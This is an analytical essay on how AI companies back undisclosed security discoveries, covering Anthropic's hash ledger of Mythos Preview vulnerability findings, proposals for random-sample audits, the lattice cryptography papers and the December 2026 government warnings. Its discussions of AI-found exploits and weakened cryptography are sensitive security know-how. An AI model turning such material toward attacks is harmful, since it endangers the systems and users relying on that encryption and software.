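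Gidney believes publicity is a serious problem for such proofs. Few people work on quantum computing, so announcing a secret could multiply the number of people looking for it by a hundred. He also warned that a proof identifies who holds the secret, which would put them at risk from criminals or governments once machines capable of the attack existed. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." Cryptographers and security experts whom Aaronson respected had given him the same advice in April.

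Those who favor publishing this attack are probably right, because nobody can use it yet and defenders have time to respond. Publishing is more dangerous when an attack works on today's computers. A short period of secrecy might then give defenders time to repair some systems, but proving that the attack exists would encourage others to search for it while the remaining systems were exposed. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, they gave no proof.

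## A public ledger of hashes for undisclosed software flaws, from April 2026

Eight days after Google published its zero-knowledge proof, Anthropic had a similar problem, but with thousands of secrets instead of one. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release. Only about 50 organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, so most outsiders had no way to test the claim.

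Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described a few flaws in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw, already patched, that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also reported thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and published hashes of some of the secret reports and exploits, using the standard hash function SHA-3.

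One hash stood for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart on a shared computer. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, but they revealed that it was in commercial use, that it was designed to prevent memory errors, and that the flaw still let a customer's program write to the host's memory. Few products fit that description, so attackers could probably learn more from it than from the hash.

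Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal what each hash stood for within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. That commitment made the hashes better evidence than an unexplained string on a forum, because a bluffing company would have had to publicly break its promise within months.

### How an entry opens

The ledger itself appeared on 22 May, as part of a dashboard about flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) explains that each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. The entry shows more information as the finding moves towards publication.

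| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and a "date committed" |
| After Anthropic sends them a report | Also the entry's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a page about the finding |

That last page normally includes the full text behind the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the text includes the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, steps for reproducing it, and a separate hash of the program that triggers the flaw. Strict rules about order and spacing ensure that the same details always produce the same hash. A reader can download the text and check its hash against the ledger.

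The listed contents do not include a salt. A long technical description would be very hard to guess even without one, but Anthropic leaves a field empty if staff did not know its value, or chose not to commit to it, when they computed the hash. An entry with many empty fields would be easier to guess, and revealing its contents would prove less about what Anthropic knew.

Anthropic never removes a hash, so readers can count the entries that never open, which limits selective reveal. If staff edit a sealed finding, the new version gets a new hash and the old entry stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. But Anthropic never publishes the text of an entry withdrawn before it opens, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was a harmless edit or a false alarm. By 2 November 2026, withdrawn entries and duplicates made up 28% of the ledger.

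### What the date proves

In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove each finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. In the November version of the dashboard, Anthropic qualified this by stating that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date on which anyone computed the hash or added it to the list.

The hash alone therefore does not prove an entry's date. If an entry dated 1 June first appeared in the update of 26 August, the hash would show only that Anthropic had the text by 26 August. Readers would have to trust the company's claim that it had the text twelve weeks earlier.

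Such gaps are likely because the company has updated the ledger in large batches. Anthropic originally promised in its *Disclosure ledger* to publish each hash "immediately" after an outside security firm confirmed the finding. But Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is a persistent critic of the ledger.

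The date matters most when someone else finds the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may have found these flaws first, with the findings then waiting in Anthropic's queue, or it may have found them after the fixes were public. A hash that was demonstrably public before the patch would rule out the second explanation, but a date from the company's records cannot.

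A serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Anthropic described in its April announcement, raises a similar question. Garrity could not find the flaw on the ledger in June, as he noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, but the dashboard listed it by November. If Anthropic hashed the details only after April, the hash is no evidence of who knew about the flaw before it became public, whatever date appears beside it.

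An independent archive's copy of the ledger would prove that the hashes on it existed by the day of the copy. An email can provide weaker evidence. On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle quoted the dashboard's totals to a public mailing list on open-source security. His email, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), is a dated record that Anthropic was claiming 1,596 reported flaws, but the totals don't prove that any individual entry existed by then.

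An outside timestamp would be stronger and would cost almost nothing. With each version of the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a checksum, a single hash of the data behind the page. Anyone could put that checksum in a Bitcoin payment or a newspaper advertisement. If the data include the whole ledger, this would timestamp every entry at once.

### How many flaws have been fixed

The dashboard's figures for 2 November shrink quickly from one stage to the next:

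| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The ledger had 7,349 entries on the same date. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more sent to maintainers, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, and the remaining 2,073 as duplicates or withdrawn.

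VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the low number of fixes a "staggering failure". Since early September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger but marked only 15 more as fixed.

That criticism is partly unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and noted that the 629 patched flaws include the 217. The ledger's labels probably lag behind events, since Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low. Cornelißen adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which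 may explain the criticism's sharp tone.

Anthropic says the backlog exists because it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate the findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic has also confirmed some flaws that it has not had time to report.

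This explains why so many findings have not reached maintainers, but not why maintainers have patched only 12% of the ones they received. Some of the reports are recent, and many projects depend on a few volunteers who receive more reports than they can read. Some maintainers may also have read the reports and decided that the findings did not matter, and a sealed entry does not show whether a finding was dismissed or is still waiting for attention.

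The backlog also delays the evidence. In June, Garrity found ten sealed entries that had passed Anthropic's 90-day target for publication, although the company's policy allows extensions. Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for high and critical flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If it does, sceptics will be able to check these entries much sooner.

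### Real flaws and serious ones

Soon after the launch, Garrity complained that Glasswing had produced "very little concrete data", according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026). Thousands of hashes did not resolve that complaint, because an unopened hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious.

The entries opened since then are a better answer, because they show that at least some of the sealed entries described real and dangerous flaws. One concerned wolfSSL, an encryption library used in cars and industrial equipment. According to The Next Web, the flaw could let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a legitimate service. Another entry concerned a flaw that let strangers read the database of websites that run on the publishing software Ghost. VulnCheck lists it as one of two Anthropic-credited flaws that attackers have used.

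Other reports turned out to be wrong or unimportant. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet decided on the other nine. This is only one project, but he had accepted a far smaller share than the outside firms, which have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed as real. The firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

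The evidence on severity is mixed too. In April, Carlini and colleagues said contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. They wrote that if this held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. By November the firms had rated 1,868 findings on the ledger and still agreed with Claude 88% of the time. But most of those findings were rated "high" rather than critical. Claude had rated 302 as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. An estimate of the number of critical flaws based on the overall agreement rate would therefore be much too large.

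Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, which Claude may not, but they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. The security firms work for Anthropic, so both groups have some stake in the ratings.

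The opened entries are also a poor guide to the sealed ones. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first, and maintainers are likely to repair the clearest and most dangerous flaws soonest. The sealed entries could therefore be considerably weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than the opened ones.

### Opening a random sample

An auditor could find out by opening sealed entries at random. If a share b of the entries is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains only genuine ones is

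(1 − b)ⁿ

With b at 5% and n at 60, the chance is 4.6%. So if all 60 entries prove genuine, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the sealed entries are bad. This limit hardly depends on the size of the ledger. In November, about 5,000 entries had not been fixed or withdrawn and were not duplicates, so that result would mean at least about 4,750 of them were genuine. This would support Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of real flaws, and the auditor would need to open only 60 entries.

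A random sample of 60 entries will probably include a bad one, though. If 5.8% of sealed entries were bad, the same as the share of findings that the outside firms rejected, all 60 would be genuine less than 3% of the time. One bad entry would raise the upper limit on the share of bad entries from about 5% to 7.7%. An auditor who expects some failures should open more entries and estimate the share directly. If the auditor opened 400 and 6% were bad, the margin of error would be a little over two percentage points.

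The auditor should also take a separate sample of the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check, since these are probably less reliable. The ledger shows Claude's severity rating once Anthropic has reported a flaw, so the auditor could sample entries rated critical to test whether the flaws are serious as well as real.

The result is meaningful only if the list is fixed before anyone knows which entries the auditor will open. An outside timestamp on the dashboard's checksum would fix the list. The auditor, not Anthropic, must then choose the entries. The auditor could announce that a future signature from the League of Entropy, the network used for time-lock encryption, will determine the sample. Nobody could predict the signature without corrupting much of the network, and anyone could later confirm that the auditor had followed it.

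Both sides must also agree beforehand on what counts as a genuine flaw, since many of the disputes over cURL were about whether a bug was a security problem. The auditor should count a chosen entry as bad if Anthropic refuses to open it or withdraws it after the list is fixed. Otherwise the company could quietly discard its failures.

Checking an entry should usually be easy, because the sealed text gives the version of the code and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Standard tools can detect memory errors as the program runs. Judging severity will take longer and will sometimes remain a matter of opinion.

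The audit would reveal up to 60 unpatched flaws to the auditor, but the public would learn only how many were genuine and how serious they were. Giving the auditor this access adds little risk, since six outside firms have already examined thousands of Anthropic's findings. The auditor could reduce the risk further by working on Anthropic's computers and keeping no copies. For a few especially dangerous entries, Anthropic could provide a zero-knowledge proof that the flaw exists instead of opening the entry.

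The audit would cover only flaws on the ledger, and more than 30,000 of the possible flaws Claude has found have no entry there. The audit also wouldn't show that Mythos Preview had found the flaws, because the ledger mixes its findings with those of other Claude models. The auditor could check which model found each sampled flaw by reading the records of the run that produced it.

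## The undisclosed cryptography findings of November and December 2026

Anthropic's ledger covers flaws in particular programs, which maintainers can usually patch. A weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method affects every product that uses the method, and replacing the method can take years. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods or publish a hash, proof or demonstration.

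Five days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Many people confused the published research with the secret findings.

### Rumours and a review group

The first public clue was the absence of cryptography from OpenAI's huge release of mathematics papers. Birch (2026) repeated this observation, made by someone else, on 22 October in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. He had also read that AI companies were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols. The absence was only weak evidence that OpenAI had held back something dangerous, since its model might equally have found nothing, or nobody might have asked it to look.

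The July attacks on HAWK and AES, both published by Anthropic, gave people more reason to take rumours seriously. According to Birch, HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew their scheme from the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers its new results on lattices. The public learned of this only two weeks later. Meanwhile rumours spread, and on 26 November *Nature* ran a story about a possible cryptographic breakthrough (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). Scott Aaronson had said he was virtually certain that AI companies held such breakthroughs. But CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) pointed out that nobody had named an algorithm or confirmed a break.

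On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) imagined in *Every call* a financial journalist phoning to ask which cryptocurrencies to sell. He replied that he had specific information about a major theoretical result that the labs would soon release, and that it would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but had no specific information about them. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about AI and mathematics had turned out to be right, and because it would be astonishing luck if every current method survived the new models.

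Readers could give the first statement much more weight than the second, which mostly reflected Aaronson's prior beliefs. The first was testimony from an expert with a reputation to lose, about something that would soon become public, and it came true within three days.

On 29 November a post on X directed people to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). By the next morning the site listed 21 cryptographers and gave the group's remit as advising researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) noted that the page for the group's first statement was still empty. Knodel thinks the launch fed the speculation it was meant to calm. The group's existence suggested there was something to review, but cryptographers might have formed it as readily for a modest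 result as for a disaster.

### A hash that AI models helped to guess

At about the same time, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted on X a hash of the title of Anthropic's unreleased paper, so that he could later prove he had known the title. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono then recovered the title using Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable models, basically by guessing everything it could plausibly be.

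The ID of a post on X encodes when it was posted. Based on the IDs of the posts that Aaronson links, Hoskinson posted the hash at about 01:45 UTC on 30 November, and DeBono posted his solution about ten and a half hours later. Anthropic announced the research nearly eleven hours after that.

The title was "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank Over ...". Most of its sixteen words are predictable to somebody who knows the field and has heard the rumours. If there were four plausible choices for each word, there would be 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible titles. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in about four seconds. Language models are well suited to listing the candidates because they learn by predicting the next word. A guess also has to match every capital letter and hyphen, but a program can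 try the variants.

DeBono's success implies that Hoskinson had not added a secret salt long enough to be useful. With one, DeBono could not have confirmed the title even after guessing it exactly.

The hash shows that Hoskinson knew the paper's exact title about 21 hours before Anthropic's announcement, but not that he had read the paper or how he had learned the title. Aaronson first described him as one of many cryptographers who had been briefed, but later changed this to "a cryptocurrency executive", the wording that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Hoskinson had also posted an unexplained hash in December 2024, which led his followers to guess at its meaning, according to U.Today's *Cardano Founder Sparks Community Speculation With Cryptographic Post* (2024).

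The recovered title also misled people about the result. Aaronson concluded from it that quantum computers could efficiently solve the structured lattice problems behind some of the new standards, though he expected the attack to be impractical. When the paper came out, he added the important qualification that the computation required rises exponentially with a quantity the title mentions only as "small rank".

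### The lattice papers

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the keys smaller but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

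Anthropic's algorithm exploits it with a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, called the rank, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k.

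The number of steps depends heavily on the polynomial. With n at 256 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps if poly(k) equals 1 and 2¹²⁸⁰ if it equals 20, to take two illustrative values. The group estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

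CIRG therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they could manage. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

Anthropic also said it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. CIRG considered Anthropic's findings meaningful support for systems that use unstructured lattices. The group also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. This would let readers compare successes with total attempts, which most announcements of AI successes omit.

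Once the papers were public, any specialist could check the argument. Readers without the training to check it had a signed assessment from people who had seen the work two weeks earlier. Aaronson wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat.

### Warnings that named no algorithm

Two days later, on 2 December, the US government confirmed that there were other findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods.

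Eight companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI, backed the call. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, as saying such a warning was "quite rare". British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat.

Outsiders then tried to work out the secret from the advice. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred, partly from which methods the NSA had flagged, that somebody had broken or badly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, such as the widely used P-256. He also thought the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the warning mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told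 him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if any attack on it is faster than it should be, even one that would take centuries.

Valsorda's inference is plausible but uncertain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the flagged methods as ones the government had not approved for its own use, so the NSA might have told operators to remove them even if nobody had discovered anything new. Schneier's source adds some support, but the source may have heard the same speculation as everyone else.

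On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a short joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

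The weaknesses very likely exist. Anthropic's earlier cryptographic claims had held up, and the NSA had evidently heard enough to act. The companies also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The move is expensive, and outsiders can check part of it, because a server reveals which methods it accepts whenever a browser connects. But progress in quantum computing would make the move sensible even without the discovery, so outsiders can infer little from the promise about how serious the weaknesses are.

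The public had almost no information about how severe the findings were. "Not an immediate threat" could mean that the attack needs more computation than anyone has available, or that it works but only a few trusted people have it.

### What the secrecy cost

The advice confused people who had to act on it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the problem, that it was "a big deal" and that people should assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Valsorda thought RSA might remain adequate for a while. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

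NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a brief statement on 3 December expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards after Anthropic's research. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the statement did not seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian fears a hurried replacement of encryption across the economy, like the repairs before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. Such a rush could take important systems down.

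There is little evidence of harm to markets. After the lattice papers appeared, CoinLab's *Anthropic lattice paper fades as BTC reclaims $60,000, ZEC +10%* (2026) reported that bitcoin had fallen overnight to $57,800 and then risen about 4% to more than $60,000. Another cryptocurrency, Zcash, rose by 10%. It is hard to tell whether the news moved either price, because both currencies rely on elliptic curves, which the lattice papers did not address, and swings of this size are common in cryptocurrencies.

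On 3 December, a few hours after the government's warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the network's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each, worth about $3 million, to more secure addresses. The timing suggests they had read the news, but it does not show that they knew more than other readers.

Aaronson says hundreds of people on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger or worse, and one demanded that his university dismiss him. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying". He replied that he had only refused to lie when commenters on his blog asked him directly, and that he had told them which claims he could vouch for. That distinction was not widely repeated, and one reader pointed out that the *New York Post* had put him on its online front page, somewhat misquoted.

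Aaronson's critics were right that even a careful statement from a famous expert can amplify a rumour. But the lattice paper confirmed what he had said he knew, and the agencies soon confirmed that there were other findings. Refusing to comment would probably also have fed the rumours, since he had commented freely on other subjects for 21 years.

### Withholding a discovery and slowing research

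There is a strong case for withholding the method, because much of the internet still uses the older cryptography, and criminals and foreign governments could use a published attack long before everyone had switched. Naming the algorithm would be less harmful, but it would show rivals where to search, and outsiders nearly matched Google's hidden quantum circuit in only 63 days. But defenders need to know what to replace first, and Valsorda's analysis shows that any useful advice to them reveals something about the findings.

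Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, agrees that findings should be published with care but opposes slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause by responsible researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

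Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. Yet by 6 December Reuters was reporting that the NSA had already shut down the labs' work on cryptography, according to Soghoian. The agency had proposed that anyone who resumed it hold a security clearance and give the government a "first look" at findings. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, writes that Google had paused too and that Anthropic had stopped two months earlier. If that is right, Anthropic had probably found something alarming by early October, though it had declined to publish that kind of timeline. He also cites an Axios report that officials feared China could steal the work.

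Mowshowitz thinks the government is best placed to decide, but he sees serious drawbacks. He expects Chinese models to catch up in about a year, and others guess six to nine months. In the meantime, defenders would not know what was about to break. Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on looking for weaknesses could leave both the public and the government more exposed. A pause in research is therefore harder to justify than secrecy about the results, unless the government uses the time to replace vulnerable systems quickly.

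### Four ways to support the December claims

The labs could have backed their statement without publishing an attack. The table lists four ways to do so and shows whether anyone had publicly used each one for the December findings by 7 December.

| Tool | Claim it could support | What it would leak | Publicly used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated hash of the full write-up | The lab had this text by this date | Almost nothing beyond the joint statement | No |
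| Breaking a fresh key | The lab can defeat a particular method in practice | Which method fails, and a rough limit on the cost | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The lab has an attack that meets stated limits | The method attacked and the limits | No |
| A report by the review group | The attack is correct, and experts have judged its cost | Whatever the report states or implies | No, though the group assessed the lattice papers |

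A hash would have fit on one line of the joint statement. The companies did not want to reveal when they made their discoveries, but a hash published on 5 December would have shown only that they had made them by then. It would help answer a question Soghoian considers central, whether the NSA or the labs found the weaknesses first, although the NSA would also have to produce dated evidence. It would also discourage exaggeration, because once the write-up became public, readers could see whether the attack was as remote a threat as the companies had implied.

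If the attack is practical, a fresh challenge would be much stronger evidence. An organiser could turn an unpredictable public value, such as a future signature from the League of Entropy, into an elliptic-curve public key whose private key nobody knows. The lab would then publish the private key or forge a signature that only its owner could make. No known method does this for P-256 in fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a bluffer could not succeed by hiring more computers, as a well-equipped group could with the 896-bit RSA number. But everyone would learn at once that P-256 was unsafe, and the panic could be far worse than in December.

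An attack that takes too much computation to run on real keys may still work on shorter ones. The best known attack on an ordinary curve with n-bit keys takes about 2^(n/2) steps. If, for illustration, the secret attack took 2^(n/3), it would need about 2⁸⁵ steps against P-256, which is out of reach. On a 180-bit curve, the old attack would need 2⁹⁰ steps and the new one 2⁶⁰. With a thousand chips that each do a billion steps a second, the old attack would take about 39 million years and the new one about 13 days. A lab that broke a random 180-bit key within a month would therefore show that it had a new method, without endangering anyone's data. This would not work if the weakness were specific to one standard curve, and it would give rivals a good idea of how the number of steps grows with key length.

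If even a small version of the attack is impossible to run, a lab could prove in zero knowledge that it has a Lean proof of a theorem about how much computation the attack takes. For any one curve, a program could find keys quickly by looking them up in an enormous table, so the theorem would have to include the computation needed to build the table. Many real attacks also rely on plausible but unproven assumptions, and for those the lab would have no complete Lean proof. Unlike Google's proof, the zero-knowledge proof should not rely on elliptic curves, because the lab might be able to break them.

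A report by CIRG would be the most practical choice. Its members could read the whole argument, test any parts that can be run, and say whether the attack is correct, roughly how far it is from practical use, and whether the government's advice is adequate. They wouldn't have to name the algorithm, although readers would study their wording as closely as they studied the NSA's. The group produced such a report on the lattice papers in two weeks, but it helped that Anthropic published the papers the same day.

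Soghoian wrote that academic cryptographers had largely been silent about the December findings. He understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. The main outside judgment available to the public was therefore that of the NSA, which both protects and breaks codes. Its advice to adopt stronger encryption is fairly credible, because stronger encryption would make its own spying harder. Its assurance that there is no immediate threat deserves less weight, because it might say the same thing to prevent a panic.
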